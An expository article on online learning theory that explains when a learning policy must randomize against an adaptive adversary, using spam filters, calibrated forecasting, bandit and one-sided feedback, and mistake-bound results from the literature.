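# When an AI Policy Must Randomize to Keep Learning from Adversarial Feedback

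## Policies, feedback and adversaries

Many AI systems keep learning while people use them. A spam filter, for example, adjusts when users correct some of its verdicts. Such a system's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into an action or an answer. A deterministic policy always makes the same choice given the same history and input, while a randomized policy assigns probabilities to the possible choices and draws one. The difference matters most when somebody wants the system to fail, because an opponent who can predict a choice can often decide what the system will learn from it. Researchers in online learning, the branch of machine learning theory that studies sequential decisions, have worked out in some detail when a learner facing such an opponent has to randomize.

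SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, is about as predictable as a filter can be because its developers publish the rules. Anybody can install a copy and test a message on it before sending the message to a real target. The developers acknowledge in *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* that some spammers, especially phishing gangs, follow the rules as they change, but they doubt that secrecy would help much. AOL kept its filter secret, and spammers apparently learned to get around it by trial and error. According to *Spam* (2004), a blog post by a member of the SpamAssassin team, spammers do this by opening an account with the mail provider, sending test messages to it, and changing them until they get through. Many spammers make no such effort, although the theory assumes that an opponent takes advantage of predictability. A published SpamAssassin rule that matches the words "My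 Wife, Jody" kept catching mail for years.

A spam filter's second weakness is that it gets little feedback on the mail it blocks, a problem Chase and Mehalel (2024) use to motivate their work in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*. Users can flag mistakes in their inbox, but they usually don't look in the spam folder. Suppose an opponent sends spam that imitates a rival shop's newsletter until the filter blocks everything of that kind, including the genuine newsletter. No user sees the newsletter, so no one corrects the filter, and since it treats each new issue the same way, no one ever will. A filter that let through a small random share of such mail would eventually be corrected, but it would also deliver some real spam.

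### The repeated game

Theorists model this as a game of T rounds between a learner and an adversary. The adversary stands for whatever produces the inputs and the feedback, malicious or not, so a guarantee against the worst adversary also covers plain bad luck. In the version that Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, study, each round goes as follows:

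1. The adversary sends an input, such as a message.
2. The learner predicts a label for it, such as "spam", possibly at random.
3. The adversary gives the learner feedback on the prediction.
4. The learner adds the feedback to its history and updates, so that the feedback can change its next prediction.

The history and the current input determine a deterministic learner's next choice, so anyone who knows these and the algorithm can compute it. The learner's answers can still change over time. For example, a policy that strictly alternates between two actions is deterministic, and so is a filter that changes its verdicts after each correction. A randomized learner uses the history and the input to compute a probability distribution over choices, then draws one at random from that distribution.

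The draw is the action the policy selects, as distinct from the distribution it is drawn from. If a filter delivers a random 5% of suspect messages and bins the rest, then each time it delivers one, the propensity of that action, meaning the probability with which the policy took it, is 0.05. Learning algorithms use the propensity to correct for rarity, giving feedback that arrives one time in twenty a weight of twenty. Policy entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. In bits it is −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero for a policy that always does the same thing, one for a fair coin, and about 0.29 for this filter.

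An opponent may know the learner's distribution without knowing what the learner will draw from it. Against the stronger adversary that Filmus and colleagues consider, a randomized learner reveals its whole distribution before the adversary decides how to choose the correct label, and draws only afterwards. The operator of the filter could therefore announce the 5% publicly and would need to keep secret only which messages will benefit.

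An oblivious adversary fixes all inputs and feedback before the interaction starts, while an adaptive adversary chooses each round's input and feedback based on the learner's past choices. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, formalize this by letting each round's loss depend on the learner's current and past actions. The adversary is oblivious if the loss depends only on the current action. Some adversaries fall in between, reacting only to the last few rounds.

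Against a deterministic learner, an adversary that adapts during the game has no advantage over one that fixes its sequence in advance. An adversary that knows the algorithm can simulate the whole game beforehand and write down the sequence it would have chosen during play. Chase and Mehalel count this in favour of determinism, because a guarantee against an adversary that fixes its sequence also holds against one that adapts.

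Two measures of success recur. The mistake bound is the largest number of errors, or expected errors if the learner randomizes, that an adversary can force. It is most useful in what theorists call the realizable case, where some rule in a known class fits all the feedback, so that the adversary cannot simply declare every answer wrong forever. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed rule in hindsight:

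Regret = (sum of the learner's losses) − (smallest sum of losses that any single fixed rule would have had)

If a filter misjudges 300 of 10,000 messages and the best fixed rule would have misjudged 250, the filter's regret is 50. Theorists say a learner is learning if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. Ignoring constants, regret of order √T is about 1,000 after a million rounds, or one extra error per thousand rounds.

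Regret is an awkward measure once the adversary adapts. The usual formula compares the learner's loss with what another choice would have lost against the adversary's reactions to the learner's real choices, a situation that could never arise. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that exploits this by finding and repeatedly playing an action to which the adversary always responds by making every option equally bad in the next round. Its regret stays low while its losses accumulate, because the alternatives appear just as bad. They propose policy regret instead, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost had it played the alternative from the beginning.

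### What the learner gets to see

Full-information feedback shows how every possible choice would have done. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an investor who puts everything into one stock each day and sees that evening how every stock did. Bandit feedback shows only how the learner's own choice did. If a website shows a visitor one of many advertisements, its operator learns whether the visitor clicked on that one, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on another.

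One-sided feedback arrives after only one kind of decision. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) gives the example of a company that interviews some of its applicants and learns much more about them than about those it turns away. Similarly, a lender sees repayment only on the loans it grants. The literature calls this apple tasting, because one has to bite into an apple to find out whether it is good.

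For yes-or-no decisions, one-sided feedback is harsher than bandit feedback. With only two labels, a learner that hears whether its guess was right can work out the correct label, so bandit feedback amounts to full information. With ten labels, a wrong guess would still leave nine candidates. Under one-sided feedback, the learner finds out everything about the round if it makes the informative decision, and nothing otherwise. *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026) similarly describes one of two actions as revealing both losses and the other as revealing neither.

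### Being made to err and being starved of signal

An adversary can do a learner two kinds of harm, and discussions of predictability often run them together. It can make the learner err. It can also starve the learner of signal, which means leaving it with feedback that does not let it tell good choices from bad ones. For a spam filter whose users report faithfully on everything in their inbox and never open the spam folder, the cases are these:

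| Verdict | The message is | Error? | Does the filter get the true label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | genuine | no | yes |
| Deliver | spam | yes | yes |
| Bin | spam | no | no |
| Bin | genuine | yes | no |

The second row describes an error the learner can learn from. In Chase and Mehalel's analysis, which assumes that at least one candidate rule is always right, a learner that wrongly gives the informative answer can eliminate every candidate that gave the same answer, while a learner that wrongly gives the uninformative answer can eliminate none. A filter that discards nearly everything when nearly all mail is spam belongs in the third row, because it rarely errs but would get no sign if the mix of mail changed.

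An adversary can exploit a predictable learner even when the learner has full information, meaning that it sees how every alternative would have done. *Online Convex Optimization and No-Regret Learning* (Belmega, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2018) describes an adversary that knows a deterministic algorithm, computes its next choice and makes that choice the bad one. The learner loses every round, and more feedback would not help because the adversary would still know its next choice.

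The opposite extreme is a game in which randomizing does not help. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, represent spam filtering with two tables, one giving the loss and the other the feedback for each combination of verdict and message type. If every entry in the feedback table is the same, the learner gets the same signal whether it was right or wrong. They call this game hopeless because the adversary can force even a randomized learner to have regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

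The game becomes learnable if the learner has a third verdict, "don't know", which carries a fixed penalty *c* but reveals the truth. With a penalty of 1 for an error, the best achievable regret over *n* rounds grows roughly as √n if *c* is above zero and at most one half, and as n^(2/3) if *c* is higher. Over a million rounds, these rates give regrets of about 1,000 and about 10,000, again leaving out constants and logarithms. Randomizing can therefore help a learner starved of feedback only where some available choice is informative, because it helps by making sure the learner sometimes takes that choice.

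### Three things called randomness

In AI systems, "random" can refer to at least three things. One is sampling during training. In reinforcement learning, a language model samples answers to a problem, a program or a person scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Only sampled answers are scored, so this randomness directly affects what the model can learn.

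Sampling in deployment works the same way but serves another purpose. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and draws one. The temperature setting flattens or sharpens this distribution, and at temperature zero the model takes the most probable token. The resulting variety in answers helps the model learn only if someone collects feedback on them and trains on it.

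Outputs can also vary when nobody intended them to. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports a test in which a language model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

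This happens because the arithmetic rounds differently depending on how many other requests the server is handling in the same batch. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, note that the result repeats exactly for a fixed batch shape, and that the variation is better thought of as a small set of arithmetic paths than as noise. Without the training penalty they propose, 53.8% of answers to a set of school mathematics problems differed in at least one token depending on whether the prompt ran alone or in a batch of 32.

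Variation of this kind is a poor substitute for a deliberate random draw, since nobody chose the probabilities and the server doesn't record them. It can also disturb deliberate sampling. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), it shifts token probabilities significantly between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly at all near 0 and 1, so a propensity computed twice may come out slightly different. In one Thinking Machines training run, the software that sampled answers and the software that trained on them produced different numbers, and the model's reward collapsed partway through unless the engineers corrected for the mismatch.

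Deliberate draws, by contrast, can be repeated exactly. Software normally makes them with a pseudorandom generator, which gives the same draws whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Replay means running a policy again with its recorded input and seed to check that it gives the recorded output. It works only if the unintended variation is controlled.

A policy may also randomize for reasons other than getting better feedback to learn from. One is to hide its plans from an opponent who can read its algorithm, as a poker player does by bluffing at irregular moments. Another is to cope with missing observations. The forum post *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* gives a small example with two actions and two states that the agent cannot tell apart. A different action is right in each state. The right action earns a reward and moves the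 agent to the other state, while the wrong one brings an equal penalty and leaves the agent where it is. An agent without memory that always plays the same action gets stuck in one state and is penalized at every step from then on, while one that flips a fair coin breaks even on average. An agent that can remember its last move does better than both by alternating, without any randomness.

There are three positions on whether a policy should randomize against an adversary. Belmega and colleagues hold that a learner must randomize if the adversary knows its algorithm, because otherwise it cannot surprise the adversary often enough to keep its regret low. Chase and Mehalel prefer a deterministic learner wherever the problem permits one, since its mistake bound holds with certainty and does not depend on what the adversary knows about the random number generator. The third position is that the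 policy should randomize its choices while the operator logs the seed and the propensities, so that an auditor can replay any decision.

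## The case that a learner must randomize

Belmega and colleagues claim that a learner must randomize against an informed adversary. They base this claim on a short argument that they credit to the information theorist Thomas Cover. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2016), in *A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning with Applications to Node Classification*, trace Cover's work on predicting sequences to 1965. The argument needs only two labels, and it holds even if the learner has full information.

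### Cover's argument

The labels are +1 and −1. In each round, the adversary computes the label that the deterministic learner is about to predict and makes the other one true, so the learner makes T errors in T rounds. We can compare the learner with two rules that ignore the input, one always predicting +1 and the other always predicting −1. *Online Prediction* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2008) also uses this comparison. Exactly one of the rules is right in each round, so at least one is right in half the rounds or more. That rule makes at most T/2 errors, so the learner's regret is at least T/2. Over 10,000 messages, a deterministic spam filter facing this adversary would misjudge all 10,000, while at least one of the rules "always deliver" and "always bin" would misjudge no more than 5,000.

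The learner can fall further behind the best single action when it has more actions to choose from. Belmega and colleagues describe an adversary that, in each round, gives the chosen action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. With A actions and T rounds, the learner must choose at least one action no more than T/A times, and playing that action every round would have earned at least T − T/A. With ten actions and a million rounds, the learner earns nothing, while the best single action would have earned at least 900,000.

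Tossing a fair coin does not solve the problem by itself. A filter that flips a coin is wrong half the time on average whatever the adversary does, but if all the mail turns out to be spam, "always bin" makes no errors and the coin's regret is T/2 again. The learner has to combine the draw with learning. The standard way to do this is an algorithm called exponential weights:

1. Keep a score for each action, equal to the total payoff it would have earned so far.
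2. Give each action a probability proportional to exp(γ × score), where γ is a positive number that sets how fast the learner reacts.
3. Draw an action from these probabilities.
4. Observe all the payoffs, update the scores and repeat.

If γ is very small, the probabilities stay nearly equal and the learner hardly uses what it has seen. If γ is very large, almost all the probability goes to the current leader, and the learner becomes nearly deterministic and so predictable. The expected regret is at most (log A)/γ + γT/2, and choosing γ = √(2 log A / T) to balance the two terms gives

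Expected regret ≤ √(2T log A)

For two labels and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 118, compared with at least 5,000 for any deterministic learner. No algorithm can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor.

The algorithm also works when the learner sees only the payoff of the action it took. It divides that payoff by the action's propensity and scores the other actions as zero for that round, which makes its estimates right on average. The bound rises to 2√(AT log A). In the game with ten actions and a million rounds, that is about 9,600, compared with 900,000 for a deterministic learner. Both bounds assume that the adversary sets each round's payoffs before seeing which action the learner draws.

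### Calibrated forecasts

A forecaster that announces probabilities also fails, even though it can hedge by saying 50% and Cover's learner has to commit to a label. Statisticians studied this case in the 1980s and found that hedging does not help.

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days on which it announces a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other number it uses. A forecaster that always announces the yearly average may meet this requirement without being much use from day to day. But calibration lets other people act on a forecast. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give the example of a traveller who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 70%. If every city's forecasts are calibrated, the traveller can use the same rule everywhere without studying each forecaster's habits.

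The statistician Philip Dawid showed in 1982 that a forecaster who updates beliefs by the rules of probability will be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Dawid thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that some set of starting beliefs would be calibrated on every possible sequence. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that none would. If the probability of rain after each forecast x is f(x), where f(x) never equals x, then the frequency of rain on days with that forecast approaches f(x) instead of x.

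V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, gives a version of Oakes' example that needs no probabilities on nature's side. It rains on every day with a forecast below 50% and on no other day. A forecaster who hedges by always saying 50% therefore sees no rain. Every forecast misses by at least 50 percentage points, so the calibration error never falls below 50%, as *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) notes.

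Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can win this game by randomizing its announcements. On a given day it might say 70% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, and nature must choose the weather before learning which. With a suitable rule for setting these probabilities, the forecasts come as close to calibrated as one likes on any sequence, including one that an opponent picks day by day. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, many editors rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review, saying the result "cannot be true", and it came out seven years after the technical report.

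Hart's own proof shows where the randomness comes in. Suppose the forecaster knows the "rainmaker's" strategy, including the probability of rain it has set for each day. The forecaster then announces that probability, rounded to the nearest 10%. For example, it says 70% when the true probability is between 65% and 75%. Over enough such days, luck shifts the frequency of rain by at most another five points, so it rains on between 60% and 80% of them, and the error is at most ten points. The forecaster thus has a good reply to every strategy of the rainmaker.

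The forecaster doesn't know the adversary's strategy, so it needs one reply that does well against every strategy the adversary might use. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a reply exists. In a finite game where both players may randomize, if a player who knows the opponent's strategy can always secure a certain score, then some single strategy secures that score against every opponent. The theorem is false if the players can't randomize. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, a player who knows the other's choice can always win, but neither heads nor tails wins against both choices.

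Hart's proof also shows that N³ days are enough to guarantee an expected error of at most 1/N. That is 1,000 days for an error of ten percentage points and a million days for one percentage point. The proof shows that a strategy exists but does not construct one. Foster and Hart later gave a simple procedure, in which the forecaster makes each day's forecast so that its error tends to offset past errors.

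The forecaster may need very little randomness. V'yugin credits Sham Kakade and Dean Foster with observing that it can compute a deterministic forecast and round it at random to a nearby value. But the rounding must get finer over time. V'yugin proves that if the possible announcements remain at least Δ apart, an adversary that knows the probabilities but not the draw can repeatedly push the average error back up to at least Δ/4. For a forecaster restricted to multiples of 10%, that is 2.5 percentage points.

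Researchers are still working out the best rate at which a forecaster's total error can grow. For each number the forecaster used, they take the gap between the rainy days it predicted and those that occurred, then add up the gaps. Foster and Vohra's bound on this total grows as T^(2/3), where T is the number of days. It stood for more than two decades, until Dagan and colleagues improved the exponent in 2025 by an amount they did not specify. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson published the first explicit improvement, an exponent of about 0.663, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*. No forecaster can get the exponent below about 0.544, a lower bound that *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) attributes to the 2025 work. Ignoring constants, exponents of 2/3, 0.663 and 0.544 give totals of about 10,000, 9,500 and 1,800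 after a million days. A deterministic forecaster facing V'yugin's sequence has a total of at least 500,000 by then.

This strict calibration test is demanding because it separates days with a forecast of 69.9% from days with a forecast of 70%. Foster and Hart show that a deterministic forecaster can pass a smoother test that pools nearby forecasts.

### When one rule is always right

In the games so far, the adversary can decide the correct answers as it goes along. Most learning problems have more structure, and the argument for randomizing looks much weaker once the adversary has to respect it. In the realizable case, where one of the candidate rules is always correct, even a deterministic learner can limit its errors. If it starts with 1,000 candidate rules and always predicts what most of the remaining ones predict, each error eliminates at least half of them, so it errs at most nine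 times.

Randomizing can improve on this kind of guarantee by at most a factor of two, as long as each input has one correct label and the learner sees it after every round. Write M_rand for the best mistake bound of any learner and M_det for the best that a deterministic learner can get. Then

M_rand ≤ M_det ≤ 2 × M_rand

The left-hand inequality holds because a deterministic learner is a special case of a randomized one. For the right-hand inequality, Filmus and colleagues convert any randomized learner into a deterministic one that makes at most twice as many errors. In each round, the deterministic learner computes the randomized learner's probabilities and predicts the most probable label.

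Suppose the copy wrongly predicts y when the correct label is z. The randomized learner gave y at least as much probability as z, and the two probabilities add up to at most 1, so it gave z a probability of at most 1/2. It would therefore have erred with probability at least 1/2 in that round. Over all rounds, then, the copy makes at most twice as many errors as the randomized learner is expected to make.

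The factor of two is attained when there are only two possible rules and they disagree about a single input. An adversary can always make a deterministic learner wrong on that input, while a learner that tosses a fair coin makes half an error on average. The feedback from that round identifies the correct rule, so neither learner errs again.

Cover's game with two labels largely fits the same pattern. The deterministic learner makes T errors and a good randomized learner makes little more than T/2, so the ratio is again about two. The difference in regret looks much larger because regret subtracts the errors of the best rule, which are themselves close to T/2. If the best rule makes few errors, a factor of two adds only a few more. A filter that would make 20 errors a year with randomization and 40 without has no pressing reason to randomize, at least if its users report faithfully on every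 message.

The conversion relies on full information because the copy needs the history that the original learner would have received to compute the original's probabilities. The copy receives that same history when the true label appears after every round regardless of the prediction, but not when feedback depends on the prediction.

### When the learner hears only "right" or "wrong"

Amit Daniely and Tom Helbertal asked in 2013 how many more mistakes a learner under bandit feedback must make if it doesn't use randomness. Filmus and colleagues answered this up to a logarithmic factor. For every number of labels k, there is a class of rules for which the best deterministic mistake bound is on the order of k times the best randomized one, even when the randomized learner faces an adaptive adversary.

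The class has two parameters, d and k. The labels are 0, 1, …, k, and there are d × k inputs. Each rule in the class gives the label 0 to at most d inputs and a single label y, between 1 and k, to all the others.

For example, suppose d = k = 100 and a system routes 10,000 messages from one client. Up to 100 of the messages are junk, and the rest all belong to the same one of 100 departments. The system has to send each message to a department or mark it as junk, and then receives only "right" or "wrong" as feedback.

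An adversary can make a deterministic system wrong on all 10,000 messages by sending each one once and answering "wrong" every time. These answers are legitimate only if some rule in the class fits them all. Since the system made 10,000 decisions, it must have sent at most 100 messages to some department, say number 37. The adversary now declares that the client belongs to department 37 and that the messages the system sent there were junk. This makes at most 100 messages junk, as the rules require. The system was wrong to send those messages to department 37, and it was wrong on all the others because they belonged there and it either sent them elsewhere or marked them as junk.

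The system is starved of signal in the sense defined earlier. When it tries department 37 and the feedback is "wrong", the client may belong to another department, or the feedback may be junk. The system can rule a department out only after 101 errors there, because junk could account for 100 of them. A system that tries each department in turn until it has made 101 errors there needs at most 10,099 errors in total, so the adversary's 10,000 is close to the most it can force on the best deterministic system.

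Now let the system randomize. Until it has found the client's department, it marks each message as junk with probability 1/2 and otherwise picks a department at random, so that each one has a probability of 1/200. If a message comes back that it has already correctly marked as junk, it gives the same answer again. Once it hears "right" about a department, it sends everything there. Its expected errors come from three places:

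- Junk messages that arrive before it has found the department. It recognizes each with probability 1/2 at every attempt, which costs on average one error per message, or at most 100.
- Other messages that arrive in the same period. Each gives it a 1/200 chance of naming the right department, so it makes at most 199 errors on average before it does.
- Junk messages that arrive later and go to the department by mistake, at most 100.

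The total is at most 399, and the general bound is 2(d + k). The adversary can still make up to 100 messages junk, but it can't use them to disguise the right department. To do that, it would have to make a message junk exactly when the system is about to name that department, and it doesn't know when that will be.

With full information, a deterministic learner would make at most 101 errors, because it could answer "junk" until its first error revealed the department and then err only on junk. The figures below show how the bounds change when d = k.

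| k | Full information | Bandit feedback, randomized | Bandit feedback, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | at most 40 | at least 100 |
| 100 | 101 | at most 400 | at least 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | at most 4,000 | at least 1,000,000 |

In this class, poorer feedback worsens the randomized learner's performance by a factor of about four at most, but worsens the deterministic learner's by a factor that grows with k. The majority-prediction conversion fails badly because it removes the improbable answers from which the randomized system learns. At the start, that system's most probable answer is "junk", with probability 1/2, compared with 1/200 for each department. A deterministic copy that always answered "junk" would be marked wrong on every message that wasn't junk, and would never learn where the client's messages belonged.

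The randomized bound in the table is at most four times the square root of the deterministic one. Filmus and colleagues show that the gap cannot be much larger. Let R be the best randomized bound and D the best deterministic one. R is at least about k/2, because finding one correct label among k by trial and error takes that many wrong guesses on average. D can exceed R by at most a factor of order k log k. Together, these bounds give R² of at least order D/log k, so R is never much below √D. It remains open whether the largest possible value of D/R is of order k or k log k.

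The Bandit-Littlestone dimension equals the best deterministic mistake bound under bandit feedback. The routing example shows that it cannot also measure how hard a problem is for randomized learners, because problems that are nearly equally hard for them can differ enormously for deterministic learners. Daniely and Helbertal had hoped that it would measure difficulty for both, as the corresponding dimension does under full information, where the deterministic and randomized bounds are within a factor of two of each other.

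These are worst cases, and the class was designed to produce them. The argument depends on many labels, an input stream that mixes one stable label with scattered exceptions, and an adversary that places the exceptions where they do the most damage. A deterministic learner still finds the department after about 10,000 errors, and from then on it errs only on junk. Determinism fails altogether only if the adversary has an unlimited supply of labels.

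### Ruling out one label at a time

*Online Learning with Set-valued Feedback* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2023) studies problems in which several answers may be correct. The learner predicts one label, the adversary then reveals the set of correct labels, and the learner errs if its prediction is not in the set. For example, if a user marks two of three search results as relevant, every ranking that puts those two on top is correct.

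In the game that separates the two kinds of learner completely, the labels are the positive integers. In each round the adversary rules out one number, and all the others are correct. For each number, the class contains one rule, which always predicts that number. The case is realizable, so there must be a number the adversary never rules out.

**Every deterministic learner is wrong in all T rounds.** In each round, the adversary computes the number the learner is about to predict and rules it out. After T rounds, the adversary has ruled out at most T numbers, so infinitely many remain, including every number larger than all the learner's predictions. The constant rule for any remaining number has been right in every round, so the adversary has followed the rules of the game. The learner's regret is T, the largest possible.

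**A randomized learner can keep its expected errors to at most one.** In each round it draws a number uniformly from 1 to T, independently of everything that has happened so far. Whatever number the adversary rules out, the learner has drawn it with probability 1/T if it lies between 1 and T, and with probability zero otherwise. The expected number of errors over all rounds is therefore at most

T × (1/T) = 1

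For T = 100, the deterministic learner errs in all 100 rounds. The randomized learner draws a number from 1 to 100 in each round and has at most a 1% chance of drawing the one the adversary rules out. If the adversary always picks a number in this range, the randomized learner makes no errors in the 100 rounds about 37% of the time, and four or more only about 2% of the time.

The learner can also push the expected number of errors below one. Over 100 rounds, drawing from 1 to 10,000 instead would bring it down to 0.01. The learner doesn't need to know T in advance either. It can draw from 1 to 2 in the first round, from 1 to 4 in the second, from 1 to 8 in the third, and so on. Its chances of error are then at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to less than one however long the game lasts.

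After each round the learner finds out exactly which number was wrong. This is formally full information, but it helps very little. After 100 rounds the learner knows to avoid at most 100 of infinitely many numbers, and it has no reason to prefer any of the others. If the learner is deterministic, the wrong number is always the one it just predicted, so it learns only that its last answer was wrong, as it would under bandit feedback. It can therefore make a new error in every round even if it never repeats an old one.

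The randomized learner ignores the feedback. It draws from the same distribution in every round and would do equally well without any feedback. In the routing example, random draws gave the system information, and it could stop randomizing once it had found the department. Here the draws only keep the adversary from hitting its target, so the learner must keep randomizing for as long as the game lasts. The most extreme separation between the two kinds of learner is therefore a result about avoiding errors, and it shows little about whether randomness gets a learner better feedback.

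With a finite number of labels, a deterministic learner can still learn the realizable problems that a randomized learner can, but it may make many more mistakes. If there are 100 numbers and the adversary must leave at least one that it never rules out, a deterministic learner that never repeats a number it has seen ruled out errs at most 99 times. A learner that draws uniformly from the remaining numbers errs at most 1/100 + 1/99 + … + 1/2 times on average, which is about 4.2. Raman and colleagues prove that deterministic learners can learn the same realizable problems as randomized ones whenever the label set is finite, and also under a more general condition.

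Two measures, both based on trees of possible games, describe the general situation. The Set Littlestone dimension is the largest number of rounds for which the adversary can answer every prediction with a set that excludes it, while always leaving some rule that fits the answers. It equals the best deterministic mistake bound. The Measure Shattering dimension replaces predictions with probability distributions. At a scale γ, it is the largest number of rounds for which the adversary can answer every distribution with a set that the learner's draw will miss with probability at least γ, while still leaving some rule that fits. In the game with the natural numbers, the Set Littlestone dimension is infinite, but the Measure Shattering dimension is zero at every scale, because a learner can make its chance of error in a round smaller than any γ by spreading its draws widely enough.

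The Measure Shattering dimension must also be finite at every scale for a learner to succeed when no rule is always right and the learner is compared with the best available rule. Learning against an adversary in this harder setting is possible exactly when a randomized learner can succeed in the realizable setting, where some rule is always right.

Randomizing is not enough in a variant of the game by Raman and colleagues, where the adversary may rule out any finite set of numbers in a round instead of just one. Any probability distribution over the natural numbers puts at least 99% of its weight on some finite set, so an adversary that knows the distribution can rule out that whole set. Against the learner that draws from 1 to 100, it rules out all 100 numbers. It can therefore make every learner, randomized or not, err in at least 99% of the rounds on average. Yet after any number of rounds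 it has ruled out only finitely many numbers, so some constant rule has always been right.

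## The case for keeping a policy deterministic

Every deterministic learner loses the game in which the adversary rules out one number at a time, but only because there are infinitely many labels. If some candidate rule is always right, deterministic learners can learn whatever randomized ones can when the set of labels is finite, and also under some broader conditions. A similar result holds when feedback is one-sided. Operators and regulators also have reasons to want a system to give the same answer to the same question.

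### When both kinds of learner can learn the same problems

Raman and colleagues trace the difference between the two kinds of learner to the Helly number, a quantity from geometry. It describes the sets of correct answers that the adversary may reveal. The Helly number is the smallest p such that every collection of these sets with no answer in common contains p or fewer sets that by themselves have no answer in common.

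If a group of intervals on a line has no point in common, then two of them don't overlap, so the Helly number of intervals is 2. It is also 2 when each input has exactly one correct label, and when the learner ranks search results that users mark as relevant or irrelevant. The Helly number is 3 when there are six possible answers and the sets are {1, 4, 5}, {2, 5, 6} and {3, 4, 6}. Any two of these sets share an answer, but no answer is in all three. In the number game, each set contains every number except one. Any finite group of these sets has infinitely many numbers in common, so the Helly number is infinite.

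With k labels, the Helly number is at most k. If no label belongs to every set in a collection, then for each label we can pick a set from the collection that omits it. This gives at most k sets, and they have no label in common either.

Raman and colleagues prove that whenever the Helly number is finite and some rule is always right, deterministic learners can learn exactly the problems that randomized learners can. To see why, suppose the adversary can make any deterministic learner wrong in the current round. Then for every answer it has a set that leaves that answer out. These sets have no answer in common, so some p of them have none. Whatever a randomized learner draws, at least one of the p sets leaves it out, so the chances of missing each set add up to at least 1. The adversary can therefore pick a set that the learner will miss with probability at least 1/p. Over the whole game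 this gives

M_rand ≥ M_det / p

For p = 2, this is the factor of two that Filmus and colleagues found for problems with one correct label. The three-set example attains a factor of three if the candidate rules are "always 1", "always 2" and "always 3". A deterministic learner errs once, while a learner that draws from 4, 5 and 6 errs with probability 1/3. In both cases, the right rule is clear after the first round.

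The theorem is weak when p is large. In the number game with 100 numbers, the Helly number is 100, and the deterministic learner makes 99 errors, compared with about 4.2 for the randomized one. A language model that writes answers of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^500 possible answers, which is finite, but too large to be useful. The result is reassuring mainly for problems whose structure keeps p small, such as ranking. Raman and colleagues leave open whether the Helly number must be finite for the two kinds of learner to coincide.

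### One-sided feedback without coins

In these games the learner sees the set of correct answers after every round. Deterministic learners looked less promising under one-sided feedback, where, apart from a few special cases, every algorithm was randomized until Chase and Mehalel found a deterministic one. A filter that bins every issue of a shop's newsletter is never corrected, but a deterministic filter can count the issues it has binned and deliver one when the count gets high enough.

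Suppose the filter receives a million messages from many senders, exactly one of whom is genuine, and must learn which one. It discards the first 1,000 messages from each sender and delivers the next. If that message is spam, a user reports it and the filter blocks the sender for good. If it is genuine, the filter has identified the genuine sender. The filter discards at most 1,000 genuine messages, and it delivers at most 999 spam messages because each delivery uses up 1,001 messages from one sender. It therefore makes fewer than 2,000 mistakes however many senders there are, even though the adversary knows exactly which messages it will deliver.

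When many candidate rules call a message genuine, waiting makes less sense. If the message turns out to be spam, the filter can discard all of those rules at once. Chase and Mehalel's algorithm covers both situations and everything in between. With n candidate rules, it works as follows:

1. Give each rule a weight of 2^(ηd), where d counts the messages that the rule called genuine and the filter binned, and η sets how fast weights grow.
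2. When a message arrives, add up the weights of the surviving rules that call it genuine.
3. Deliver the message if the total is at least n, and otherwise bin it.
4. If a delivered message turns out to be spam, discard every rule that called it genuine.

With η = √(log₂ n / T), the filter makes at most 7√(T log₂ n) + 1 errors. For a million messages and a billion candidate rules, that is about 38,000. The filter bins about 5,500 messages before it tries a rule that no other rule agrees with, but only about 180 if half of the rules agree. With only 1,000 rules, a simpler policy that delivers every message any surviving rule classifies as genuine does better. Each error then eliminates at least one rule, so the filter makes at most 999 errors.

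The algorithm extends to infinite classes of rules. The Littlestone dimension L of a class is the best deterministic mistake bound under full information, and over T rounds a class of dimension L behaves like about T^L separate rules. The one-sided mistake bound is then of order √(L T log T), so a deterministic learner can learn from one-sided feedback any class that is learnable with full information. A randomized learner's bound is of order √(L T), which over a million rounds is smaller by a factor of about four, ignoring constants. For some classes this gap is real, but it is small compared with the number of mistakes one-sided feedback adds for both kinds of learner, since under full information the bound would be L and would not grow with T.

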